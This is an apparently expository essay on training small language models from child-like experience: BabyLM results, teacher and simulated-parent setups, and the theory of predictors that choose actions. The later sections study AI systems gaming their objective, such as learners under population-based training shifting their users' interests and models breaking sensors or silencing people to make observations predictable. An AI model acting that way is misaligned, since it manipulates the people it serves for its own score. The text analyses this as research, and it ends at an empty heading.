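| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Word similarity (correlation) | Inherited properties | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 142,094 | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Largest family | 725,600 | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2,841,873 | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |
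| Guessing | | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

So the model had begun to learn grammar and had learned next to nothing about the world. GPT-BERT did about the same.

Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home may be too narrow to teach much about the wider world, and that books and outings might fill the gap. A transcript also leaves out what the speakers could see or feel. A father who says "careful, hot" beside the stove has no reason to add that stoves burn people, because his daughter can feel the heat, but a model trained on the transcript gets only his words.

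Scores on all four tests rose steadily when the researchers trained the same designs on more text, going from 10 million to 200 million words of invented conversations between children and caregivers. But those conversations were written by GPT-4, which was trained on far more text than any child encounters, and they may contain more facts about the world than real family conversations do. In most comparisons, scores rose at a different rate with the invented conversations than with the real ones.

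Models trained on some families' speech scored higher than models trained on similar amounts of other families' speech. This is only weak evidence that the speech made the difference, because rerunning the same training from different starting weights often changed the score by about as much as changing the family did. Mixing more families together didn't reliably help. At about 725,000 tokens, GPT-2 scored 59.6% on grammar with two families and 56.6% with twenty. The features of the speech that predicted a good model included how strongly one word predicts the next and how much of the child's own talk the transcript contains. The researchers considered 175 features across only 25 sets of training text, so some of these links could easily be coincidences, although they did check which features kept turning up under three statistical methods.

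The researchers also compared the models with the children. They used vocabulary checklists that the parents had filled in every few months to estimate the age at which half of children say a given word. The probabilities that the models gave to words were somewhat related to these ages, but no model predicted the ages better than a simple formula based on how often each word occurs. The models may therefore capture little about word learning beyond the fact that children tend to learn common words early.

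### Grammar from 100 million words

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. This is much closer to a full childhood's worth of language. The organisers offer a standard collection of text, which in 2025 contained about 29 million words of conversation with children. The rest was mostly children's books, film subtitles, adult dialogue and Simple English Wikipedia.

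Bazin and colleagues compared the results of the first three years with those of related studies. On BLiMP, a broad grammar test made of sentence pairs, the best model was a GPT-BERT that scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score a little under 90%. The best model trained purely by next-token prediction, a GPT-2, scored 75% after training on 100 million words. Models seem to learn more grammar from the same text when they fill in blanks, though this is less like what a listener does, because a listener hears the words in order.

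The models did much worse on constructions that linguists regard as hard to learn from examples. To turn "The boy who is hungry can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who had only noticed that some verb moves forward might move the first one and say "Is the boy who hungry can swim?" Children learn the right rule even though most of the sentences they hear fit both. Models trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children did not reliably favor the right rule. On a newer test of such constructions, a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65%, and it did barely better than chance on questions like this one. Training on 50 million words did not fix this.

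Wilcox and colleagues, who organised the first challenge, are more positive. They stress that its best models scored within a few percentage points of people on judging grammar. Both assessments could be right if 100 million words are enough to learn common patterns but not rare ones.

The word limit also allows more training than it appears to, because a model can go through the same text repeatedly. Since 2025 the rules have allowed up to ten passes, so a model with 100 million words of text can process a billion. In the first two years there was no limit on repetition. The organisers defended this by saying that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from the memory. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified this as an account of how children learn syntax.

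Training a language model on speech to children seems to make little difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did exactly as well on BLiMP as ones trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. The evidence is mixed, though, because in another study a GPT-2 did better with a mixture of mostly speech than with Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues offer two explanations for why speech to children might not help more. It may be no more informative than other text, in which case children must learn from it in a different way. Or children may respond to something that the models can't detect in a transcript, such as whether the speaker is the person who looks after them.

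The 2026 challenge added a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from a combined 100 million words. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that in early May, before entries were due, the best grammar score posted for any of these languages was 80.75%, on the English test in the ordinary 100-million-word category. GPT-BERT reached 86% in 2024, when the challenge did not yet limit how many times models could go through their text.

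### Pictures and head-camera video

Transcripts leave out what the child sees, but a model can also be trained on video. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child, together with transcripts of the speech. The model learned to match video frames with the words people said at the time. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

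This shows that a child's own view of the world contains enough information to link some words to things, without any built-in knowledge of what words are for. But the test covered names for visible objects, which are among the easiest words to learn this way. Pictures help less with words like "because" or "promise". The model also learned by pushing the representation of a frame towards that of the words that accompanied it and away from that of other words, rather than by next-token prediction.

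BabyLM tried something similar with ordinary pictures, and the results were poor. In 2024 and 2025 it ran a category in which half of the 100 million words came with images, and no entry in either year beat the organisers' own models. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the only entry in 2025 averaged 19.9 on the language tests, against 31.1 for the best of the organisers' picture models and 43.5 for their best model without pictures. The reasons may have been partly practical. For copyright reasons, entrants had to go through a cumbersome download process, and many used image features that the organisers had computed in advance instead of training the visual part themselves. Captioned photographs are also not much like a childhood, because a caption describes what is in the picture, whereas a parent holding a spoon is more likely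 to say "open wide".

Researchers are still pursuing the idea. *The BabyVLM Workshop* at NeurIPS announces a new competition for small models that learn from vision and language together. Its themes include recordings from the child's point of view.

### A teacher that responds

All of these experiments used training data and not an environment, so the model had no influence on what it read or saw. In 2025 BabyLM added a category in which a small student model could learn by interacting with a larger one. The organisers supplied a method for others to improve on, which works like this:

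1. The student, a GPT-2, receives the first 256 tokens of a passage from the BabyLM text and writes a continuation.
2. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, rewrites the continuation to make it more grammatical, more coherent and more relevant to the passage.
3. The student trains on the corrected passage by next-token prediction, going over it seven times.
4. The student then trains twice more on a comparison between the two continuations, which makes the teacher's version more probable and its own less probable.

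The whole cycle runs 20 times, each time with new passages. The comparison in the last step uses a method called SimPO, which computes a loss from the average log probability per token of each version:

loss = −log σ(2 × [average log p(teacher's version) − average log p(student's version)] − 1)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the teacher's version averages −2.0 per token and the student's own averages −1.5, plausibly higher because the student generated it. The expression in the outer brackets is then −2 and the loss is 2.13. If training moves the averages to −1.2 and −2.2, the expression rises to 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. Because of the final −1, the teacher's version has to average clearly higher than the student's for the loss to be low.

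The student's output now affects what it learns next, so the teacher is a kind of environment. But the exchange ends after one reply, so the student never has to deal with the consequences of its output.

The winning entry in this category used reinforcement learning. The student model continued a story, and its reward was a Llama model's scores for coherence, readability and creativity. The table compares both methods with the organisers' text-only models. "Human-likeness" here includes whether people read a word more slowly when the model gave it a low probability.

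| Model | How it learned | Human-likeness | Language tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Text only | 17.1 | 55.4 | 36.2 |
| Organisers' interactive GPT-2 | Text and a teacher's corrections | 20.4 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
| Winning interactive entry | Text and a teacher's scores | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Best GPT-BERT | Text only | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |

Charpentier and colleagues concluded that interaction is not yet as effective as training on natural text. The six-point gap between the winner and the best text-only model supports their conclusion, but much of it may come from GPT-BERT's different design. The GPT-2 with a teacher scored about a point higher on average than a GPT-2 trained only on text, which is a small gain for a considerably more complex setup. It became more human-like but slightly worse at language tasks.

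For 2026 the organisers dropped the separate categories for interaction and images because too few people had entered and no interactive model had beaten the text-only entries (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Entrants may still use a teacher or images in the main categories if they keep to the word limits.

### A simulated parent

BabyLM's teachers corrected or marked written work, which parents of one-year-olds rarely do. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) built something closer to a conversation at home. Their "child" was a very small GPT-2 with under 3 million weights, which they first trained on about 725,000 words that real parents had said to babies up to 12 months old. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the parent. It received a description of a play session, such as a tray of textured objects to explore, and talked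 with the child model for 25 turns. The child's age in Gemini's instructions rose from 12 to 36 months over the course of training.

After each turn, Gemini also rated the child model's last remark from 0 to 100 for how easy it was to understand, regardless of grammar. The rating was the reward for reinforcement learning, and the conversation continued with the updated model.

The ratings rose by roughly 12 points over about 4,000 rounds. This is the least surprising result, because the same ratings served as the reward, but the researchers also had GPT-4 rate a sample of the remarks, and its ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's (r = 0.57). The model's remarks also became more similar to those of real 20-month-olds, which is more interesting because the reward involved no comparison with real children. The researchers think that a speaker who knows little and wants to be understood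 does best to keep things simple, as small children do.

The model's grasp of grammar and meaning didn't improve consistently. In one test it had to choose the right form of an invented word, such as "wugs" for more than one "wug". It got 5 out of 11 right before the conversations and 4 afterwards. In another test it picked the odd one out of three words 51% of the time before and 52% after, where guessing would give 33%. So in this experiment, the model learned what it knew about language from prediction, and reward changed how it used that knowledge.

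Byrnes's dilemma applies here on a small scale. The model came to speak more like a child because the researchers gave it a substitute for a child's motive, which was one number per remark. Xu and colleagues point out that even this motive is incomplete. A child usually wants to be understood so that she can get something else, such as a drink of water, whereas their model was trained only to be understood.

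### Practice in dialogue games

The LM Playschool Challenge of 2026 also tested learning through conversation, but it started with models that had already been through ordinary pretraining. Entrants tried to improve these models with dialogue games, in which a model might have to guess a word from feedback on earlier guesses or find its way through a series of rooms. The aim was to find out whether such practice makes models better at acting over several steps. The challenge suggested methods such as rewards for curiosity and a "caregiver" model that gives corrections.

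The main score is the average percentage of games that a model completes without breaking the rules, multiplied by its average quality score in those games. A model that completes 83.3% of its games with an average quality of 68.6 out of 100 scores 57.1.

Many entries improved substantially on the games they had practised. In *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, Huq and Madhyastha (2026) began with a 2-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 that completed 29% of the practice games. After they trained it to imitate transcripts of successful games, it completed 86%. They then trained it on single moves from those transcripts. A larger model helped choose the examples and wrote realistic mistakes for the smaller model to correct. This second stage improved how well it played but didn't change how many games it could finish.

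Little of this carried over to new kinds of game. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) gives the official results for all entries. On unfamiliar games, every entry built on the 2-billion-parameter model gained between 4 and 12 points, and every entry built on a larger model lost points. The best of the small entries scored 15.6, below the 18.0 scored by an untrained model twice the size. In Li's own entry, more than four fifths of the improvement on unfamiliar games came from variants of Wordle, the word-guessing game that Li had concentrated on. The entry completed a slightly smaller share of unfamiliar games than before.

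The contest provides little direct evidence about childhood, because the models had already read an enormous amount. Both these entries also learned largely by imitating transcripts, and only part of Li's training used games the model had played itself. But children's games are supposed to teach more than how to play them. If practice in 2026 mostly taught models the particular games they practised, an upbringing would need either much more variety or a learner that draws more general lessons.

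### Order and timing

Children hear simple sentences before complicated ones. Training a model in a similar order, planned by difficulty, is called curriculum learning, and it has been the most popular approach among BabyLM entrants. They have sorted text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how deeply clauses nest, but according to Bazin and colleagues, none of these orders has improved results consistently. Some entrants have done better by letting the model's own state determine the order, for example by choosing the text that most influences its current predictions. Such methods may have no counterpart in childhood, since nobody recalculates the best next sentence for a child. However, a child who walks away from a boring story is also selecting her input according to what she already knows.

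Changes in the learner may matter more than changes in the text. People who first encounter a language late in childhood rarely master its grammar, which has led many researchers to believe in a critical period for learning language. One explanation is that young children benefit from their poor working memory, because keeping only a few words in mind leads them to notice local patterns first and build on them later.

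Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, tested this by giving a small GPT-2 a memory that grows. To predict the next word, a transformer gives each earlier word a score for relevance. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the score in proportion to the distance d between the words, and reduced the penalty with each pass t through the training text:

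penalty = mₜ × d, where mₜ = m₀ × rᵗ and r lies between 0 and 1

If m starts at 1, a word five places back loses 5 points, which cuts its weight relative to a word with no penalty to less than 1% of what it would have been. With r = 0.6, after five reductions the same word loses about 0.4 points and keeps 68% of that weight. The model can use little more than the last few words at first and gradually gains access to earlier words.

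After training on 5 million words of speech to children, this model scored 62.2% on the grammar test that Feng and colleagues used. The same model scored 56.5% without a memory limit and 56.8% with a fixed one, so the gain came from letting the memory grow. The improvement was very uneven. The model became much better at choosing between forms like "he" and "him", but much worse at sentences that leave out a repeated word, and it stayed at chance on subject-verb agreement.

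The researchers repeated the experiment with Wikipedia in place of speech to children, and the growing memory helped nearly as much, raising the score from 54.7% to 59.1%. This suggests the benefit came from the learner and had little to do with how parents talk. The growing memory is hard to classify in the terms of the debate between Viteri and Byrnes. A schedule for relaxing a penalty is part of the training procedure, which Viteri counts as nurture, but parents do not arrange the growth of a child's memory.

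Language models don't seem to develop critical periods on their own. Mita and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Constantinescu and colleagues, who introduced a second language at different points in training and found that a late start did not harm models the way it harms people. To produce a similar effect, they had to make the weights progressively harder to change. Mistakes in a model's early training may therefore be less permanent than in a child's upbringing, though the benefits of good early training would also be easier to undo.

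### Learnability and character

Some linguists argue that children must be born with knowledge of grammar because what they hear is too sparse to teach it. Wilcox and colleagues explain that if a network without such knowledge learned the same rules from the same amount of language, it would show that the rules can be learned without it, though not that children learn them that way. The network must not have advantages that children lack, so a model trained on trillions of words can't provide this evidence.

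A model's failure to learn proves less than a success. When a GPT-2 can't learn to form questions from 50 million words, perhaps no general-purpose learner could, or perhaps GPT-2 is poorly suited to the task. Bazin and colleagues therefore conclude that current models have neither refuted nor confirmed the case for innate grammar.

The same kind of experiment could in principle test the hope that upbringing produces good values. Researchers would train a predictor on a child's share of experience, without anything like innate social drives, and see whether it came to treat people well. If it did, Byrnes would be wrong about what a childhood requires. None of the studies above tried to measure this. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official BabyLM tests for 2026, which cover grammar, everyday knowledge, keeping track of objects, reading times and the order in which models learn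 words. Some of the everyday knowledge items are about social situations, but a model can pass them by predicting that a child will cry when someone takes her toy. That doesn't show whether the model would take the toy itself.

Values would also be hard to measure in models this limited. Researchers usually study a large model's values by describing a dilemma and asking what it would do. Charpentier and colleagues looked into replacing some of their tests with plain questions of this sort and found that models trained on so little text could not handle them reliably. If a model scores 50% on everyday plausibility, its answers about whether a lie was kind don't reflect a settled view.

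The closest thing to evidence about character came by accident, when researchers trying to hold longer conversations between a BabyLM and a teacher found that the small model sometimes produced hate speech. A later analysis, which Gul and colleagues summarise, showed that the standard BabyLM training collection contained racist and sexualised text, and proportionally more toxic sentences than the text used to train some much larger models. The organisers released a cleaned version for 2026. The model that produced the hate speech had only learned which words were likely to come next. A child can also pick up a slur, from a film or an older cousin, but when she repeats it she sees from people's faces that she has hurt someone, and she usually minds.

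## What happens when a next-token predictor chooses actions

A child learns what a slur does by saying it to someone, but most of the models in those experiments never interacted with anyone. Viteri didn't see this as a deep obstacle, because he regarded predicting a token as an action like any other. Predictions are easy to turn into actions. To produce a chatbot's reply, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model predict the next one. But a model that predicts other people's actions very well can make systematic mistakes when choosing its own.

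### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

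Write θ for the box with the prize, a for the box that somebody opens, and o for what they find. The recordings follow these rules:

P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2

P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, otherwise 0

P(o = prize | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, otherwise 0

As a spectator, the model does as well as anyone could. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 until the expert moves. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

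P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

so the model predicts the prize with certainty, and it is right.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it chooses at random and picks box 1. The record looks exactly as it would if the expert had picked box 1, so the same calculation again gives probability 1 that the prize is there, although the true probability is one half. If the model had picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

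The expert's choice was evidence because the location of the prize caused it. The model's choice came from a random number generator and is evidence of nothing. The repair is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which cuts the link between the action and its usual causes:

P(o = prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ P(o = prize | θ, a = 1) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The sum runs over both values of θ. The only change is that P(θ) replaces P(θ | a). The model can still learn from what it finds, since a frog in box 1 means the prize is in box 2, but it learns nothing about where the prize is from its own choice of box.

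| What has happened | Belief that the prize is in box 1 | Predicted chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|
| The expert has opened box 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The model has picked box 1 and treats this as evidence | 1 | 1 |
| The model has picked box 1 and treats this as an intervention | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In an example from Ortega and colleagues, experience often fails to correct the delusion quickly. There are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The recorded expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If a deluded model tries machine 3 and wins nothing, the loss should make it three times less confident in machine 3 relative to any other, because a loss is three times as likely on a bad machine. But the model also treats its own choice as an expert's choice, which is six times as likely if machine 3 is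 the best. Its relative confidence in machine 3 therefore doubles after a loss. In three sample runs of twenty plays, the deluded model settled on a wrong machine twice, while a model that treated its choices as interventions found the best machine all three times.

### When the delusion disappears

The problem arises only when the demonstrator was influenced by a hidden cause, something missing from the model's input. If the input also includes the prize's location, the model's own choice adds no information, and treating the choice as evidence or as an intervention gives the same answer. The same holds approximately when the observations reveal nearly everything the demonstrator knew. Ortega and colleagues therefore think the effect may be negligible in many domains.

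Family life is probably not one of those domains. When a father says "the keys are on the hook", he has usually seen them there. A model trained on transcripts learns that such statements tend to be true. If asked where the keys are, it may sample "on the hook" as a plausible guess, then talk as though somebody had seen them there. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that this is one way a language model comes to insist on a fact it has made up.

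More recordings don't help. If the model picks box 2 where the recorded expert picked box 1, the recording doesn't include what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues note that even data containing every possible sequence wouldn't help, because the hidden cause shaped which sequences occurred. Their remedy needs a live expert. The model acts, the expert reveals what they would have done, and the model is trained to predict the expert's choice, while its own action stays in the history. Over many tasks, the model learns that its own past actions carry no information about hidden causes.

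Douglas and colleagues tried to fix this without an expert by training the model on the results of its own actions. They built a game in which a player opens a padlock by flipping 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game and five were random. The recorded experts always knew the whole code, so a small transformer trained on their games learned to predict that the lock would open once a player had flipped the last switches. When the model played, it had to guess the five random digits, but it still predicted success. The gap between its predicted and actual chances of success was 1.39, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. The gap fell to 0.18 after they trained the model on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures.

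The model opened the padlock 16.3% of the time before this training and 17.1% afterwards, so it became more realistic but not much better at the game. The expert recordings still helped, since a model that learned only from random play opened the lock 0.05% of the time.

Post-training gives modern chatbots something of this kind, and there is evidence that it changes how they process their own words. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had several models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by other models, and measured how uncertain each model was about each next token. Each of five large chatbots was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 showed almost no difference. In OLMo-3, the effect first appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, but only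 for text in the assistant's part of the conversation. Further training on preferences extended it to text elsewhere.

A model has to recognise its own actions before it can treat them as interventions, and pretraining alone does not seem to produce this ability. But a model can become less uncertain without treating its actions as interventions, and the experiment does not separate two possible causes of the lower uncertainty. A chatbot that has started to say the keys are on the hook may be surer of its next word because it has settled on a sentence, which is harmless, or because it now treats its own words as evidence that the keys are there, which is the delusion.

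### Viteri's loop, step by step

Viteri's proposal to divide the text into observations, states and actions bears on this problem too. In the exchange with Byrnes, Viteri described a cycle that works roughly as follows:

1. Some text arrives from the environment, and a program puts it under "Observation".
2. The program opens a fresh context containing the "State" that the model wrote last time. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights so that the model would have given the observation a higher probability.
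3. The model writes a new "State", which summarises what it needs to remember.
4. The model writes an "Action", which goes out to the environment, and the next observation comes back.

If the model says the keys are on the hook and the mother answers that they aren't, her answer is the next observation, and the model's weights change to give such answers a higher probability. In the prize-or-frog game, the model would find a frog half the time, and its predicted probability of a frog would move towards one half. The loop should therefore correct the model's delusions about what follows its own actions, much as retraining did in the padlock game.

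Viteri thought the model would come to act in ways that made its environment more predictable, because gradient descent would then change its weights less. Such a model would have something resembling a motive, though nobody had programmed it in directly.

### The string that is easy to predict

Byrnes tested the idea on an ordinary next-token predictor with an invented set of training strings. In 99.9% of them, "AB" comes before ten random characters. In the other 0.1%, "AC" comes before ten more Cs. Byrnes said that after "A", the model would give B a probability of 99.9%. If it chose letters to make later ones easier to predict, it would favour C instead, because everything after C is trivial to predict.

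The loss confirms this. A model that gives B its true probability has an average loss on that letter, in bits, of

−0.999 log₂ 0.999 − 0.001 log₂ 0.001 ≈ 0.011

A model that reverses the probabilities, giving C 99.9%, has an average loss of

−0.999 log₂ 0.001 − 0.001 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 9.96

The later characters don't make up for this. Suppose each random character is drawn uniformly from the 26 letters of the alphabet. Each then adds log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits, to the loss, so ten add about 47. Giving C more probability doesn't remove the random characters, because the strings were already written. The later characters therefore add an average of 46.96 bits per string across the training set, whichever letter the model favoured after "A". The honest model's average total is 46.97 bits, and the other model's is 56.91.

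Viteri agreed that a pure predictor would say B, but explained that he had meant his own loop, where actions have a separate place from observations. To suit that loop, the example has to be changed so that the model's action is the choice between B and C, and the environment sends ten random letters after B and ten Cs after C. Choosing B now leads to 47 bits of loss, and choosing C to almost none. This doesn't yet show whether training would push the model towards choosing C.

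### Two ways to lower the loss

Let π(a) be the probability that the model takes action a, and L(a) the loss on the observation that follows. Both depend on the model's weights. The average loss is

E[L(a)] = Σ π(a) L(a)

and the product rule gives its gradient:

∇E[L(a)] = Σ π(a) ∇L(a) + Σ L(a) ∇π(a)

Since ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), this is the same as

∇E[L(a)] = E[∇L(a)] + E[L(a) ∇log π(a)]

Following the term E[∇L(a)] downhill makes the model better at predicting what comes after the actions it already takes. Following E[L(a) ∇log π(a)] downhill makes the model less likely to choose actions that lead to observations it predicts badly.

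Step 2 of Viteri's loop uses only the prediction term, since its loss covers the observation's text and not the choice of action. Adding the choice term turns the procedure into reinforcement learning that minimizes prediction error. Training then scores the model's own replies, as an upbringing without a demonstrator was found to need, and a reply scores higher the better the model predicted its consequences.

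In the two-letter game, suppose the model chooses C with probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a single adjustable weight. Suppose also that it already predicts the Cs perfectly and the random letters as well as possible. The prediction term is then zero on average, because no change would improve the predictions. The average loss is 47(1 − q), so the choice term is −47q(1 − q), which is −11.75 at q = 0.5. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 raises z from 0 to about 0.12 and q from 0.5 to about 0.53. Further steps move q steadily towards 1. Without the choice term, training would not push q towards 1, however long it ran.

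Byrnes's doubts were therefore justified for the loop as Viteri described it. Adding one more term would make the loop do what Viteri expected, but someone has to add it, which amounts to deciding what the model's goals should be.

### Can small losses hold a model in place?

Viteri also made an argument that does not need the choice term. Larger losses tend to produce larger changes to the weights. If a model happens to act in ways that lead to predictable observations, its weights will hardly change, so it will probably keep acting that way. If its actions lead to surprising observations, its weights will keep changing until it acts in ways that lead to predictable ones.

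A model could in principle drift toward quiet behavior without ever being rewarded for it. Suppose it switches between quiet and surprising behavior, with a 1% chance at each step of leaving the quiet behavior and a 10% chance of leaving the surprising behavior. In the long run it will be quiet 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, of the time. But this drift comes from random changes, and in a network with billions of weights, most of those would damage the model's other abilities long before they happened to make it quieter. Viteri called the drift an empirical prediction that could be wrong, and said his article did not depend on it.

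*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests experimentally when a learning system will change the data it receives to make its task easier. For example, a news recommender might shift its readers' interests towards whatever is easiest to predict. The paper calls an incentive for this behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there.

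In the simplest test, a learner guesses two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Always guessing zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the first and zero for the second raises the error on the first to about 1.25 but eliminates the error on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner that took its future errors into account would therefore guess just over 0.5 for the first number.

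Ordinary gradient descent ignored the incentive and so passed the test, as we would expect from the gradient above. The result is not quite decisive against Viteri, because the test is harsher than his loop. In the test, the guess that makes the future easier has its own loss, which keeps pulling it back to zero, whereas an action in Viteri's loop has no loss of its own. So the experiment is good evidence that a direct gradient beats blind drift, but it doesn't show how strong the drift is when nothing opposes it.

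The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These learners could fail the test badly. Each still followed the ordinary gradient, but those that happened to make their own futures easier scored better, so the method copied them, including their weights. In a simulated news service, the same addition made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

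Viteri remarked in the exchange that "gradient descent is also evolution", but Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that the difference matters a good deal. Gradient descent on predictions did not produce learners that made the future easier to predict, but selection among whole learners did. This could happen in a household project without anyone intending it. If a company placed twenty models with twenty families and kept copying the ones with the lowest prediction error, it would favour any model whose behaviour had made its family more repetitive. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in their simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

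### Dark rooms and broken sensors

Suppose the engineers add the choice term, and the model learns to act so that its observations are easy to predict. A commenter, tailcalled, asked whether breaking one's own sensors wouldn't be the most straightforward way to make an environment predictable. A camera covered with a cloth, for example, always produces the same black frame. Viteri asked in reply whether language models learn to break their sensors. They generally don't, but ordinary pretraining has no choice term and gives them no sensors to break, so this is little reassurance about a system that has both.

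A language model that chose its actions to minimize prediction loss would make a strange child. If it minimized the total loss on its mother's words, it would do best when she said nothing. Asking about her day might bring a 60-word answer at 5 bits per word, for a loss of 300 bits, while a sullen reply that made her leave the room would add almost no loss. If it minimized the average loss per word instead, it would do better by getting her to recite the same nursery rhyme every evening. Small children also ask for this kind of repetition, but they eventually tire of it, and nothing in this objective would make the model do so.

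Neuroscientists call a version of this objection the dark-room problem. Karl Friston's theory of active inference treats perception and action as two ways of reducing surprise. An animal can revise its expectations to fit what it senses, or act to make what it senses fit them. Critics asked why animals don't then find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

Friston and others have replied that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and that animals expect to be warm, fed and often in company. A person in a dark room soon gets hungry. If her model gives hunger a probability of 0.01 and being fed a probability of 0.99, the surprise of hunger is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, while the surprise of being fed is about 0.01. She leaves the room to find food because staying would be more surprising.

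This works only if the expectation of food stays fixed. After a month of hunger in the dark, an ordinary predictor would give hunger a probability of 0.99, and hunger would no longer be surprising. Active inference therefore needs some expectations that experience cannot change, which function as drives. Douglas and colleagues likewise list active inference among several formulations that researchers can regard as equivalent to one approach to reinforcement learning. Evolution could have given animals these fixed expectations, but a programmer would have to choose them for a machine, which is Byrnes's dilemma again.

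Another reply is that active inference also values actions expected to yield information, so a creature would explore the room and perhaps look outside before settling down. That helps, but simple minimisation of surprise does not include this preference for information. It is an added motive, similar to the rewards for novelty or progress that other researchers use.

Viteri allowed that people might do more than minimise surprise. When another commenter asked how he connected prediction with human values, he replied that there seemed to be some further "targeting stage". He said this stage need not be reinforcement learning, and gave the decision transformer as an example.

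### Predicting what a successful agent would do

The decision transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a predictor that produces purposeful behaviour when given a target reward. Its training data consists of recorded games or tasks in which each step includes the total reward still to come. For example, a step in a game might list 1 point to come, the current position and the move made. The model learns from these records by ordinary prediction. To use it, someone enters a high number for the reward to come, and the model produces the kind of move that usually appeared with such a number in the records.

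When Byrnes insisted that a child's learning involves reinforcement learning, Viteri replied that he thought decision transformers included it in his account, though he wasn't sure. He was partly right, because the training data does contain rewards. But the training algorithm treats them as more text to predict, and never calculates which action would be best for the model itself.

Douglas and colleagues show what can go wrong with a game of three rounds, in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds win for certain. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. The best strategy is obviously to play three diamonds. Now train a perfect predictor on players who choose at random, and ask it for a winning game. One random player in eight plays three diamonds and wins. Half of them start with a heart, and half of those win,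 which is one player in four. So among the winners,

P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

The model therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. It would win every game it started with a diamond, because it would keep playing diamonds, but the players it learned from mostly failed to. The model chooses its first move as if someone less competent were going to make the rest, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence.

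Retraining on the model's own winning games fixes this too. The odds of starting with a diamond double each round, so the chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3, then to 4/5. The researchers proved that in games with a fixed number of rounds and a finite number of moves, repeated retraining leads to the best possible strategy, provided the original players made each possible move at least some of the time. They also tested the procedure on a small transformer that had learned from all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses. Against an opponent who moved at random, the model scored an average of 0.57 when it went first, counting a draw as half a win. Asking it to win raised this to 0.71, and two rounds of retraining on its own games raised it to 0.83.

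Asking for an outcome can also bring back the self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues point out that the model treats a goal someone sets as evidence about hidden causes, just as it does with its own actions. Imagine training a model on recordings of a boy who asks for ice cream only when he has noticed that his mother is in a good mood, and who always gets it. If the model can't see her mood and is prompted with "she says yes", it will take the prompt as evidence that she is in a good mood, so it will ask for ice cream at any time and expect to get it.

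For an upbringing, though, the bigger difficulty is assigning the rewards. A game has a score, but a recording of family life doesn't include a measure of how well each day went from the child's point of view. Somebody would have to decide whether being comforted after a fall is worth more than winning an argument with a brother. The decision transformer still needs a reward function, even though it moves that function out of the training algorithm and into the data and the prompt.

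### What Viteri built later

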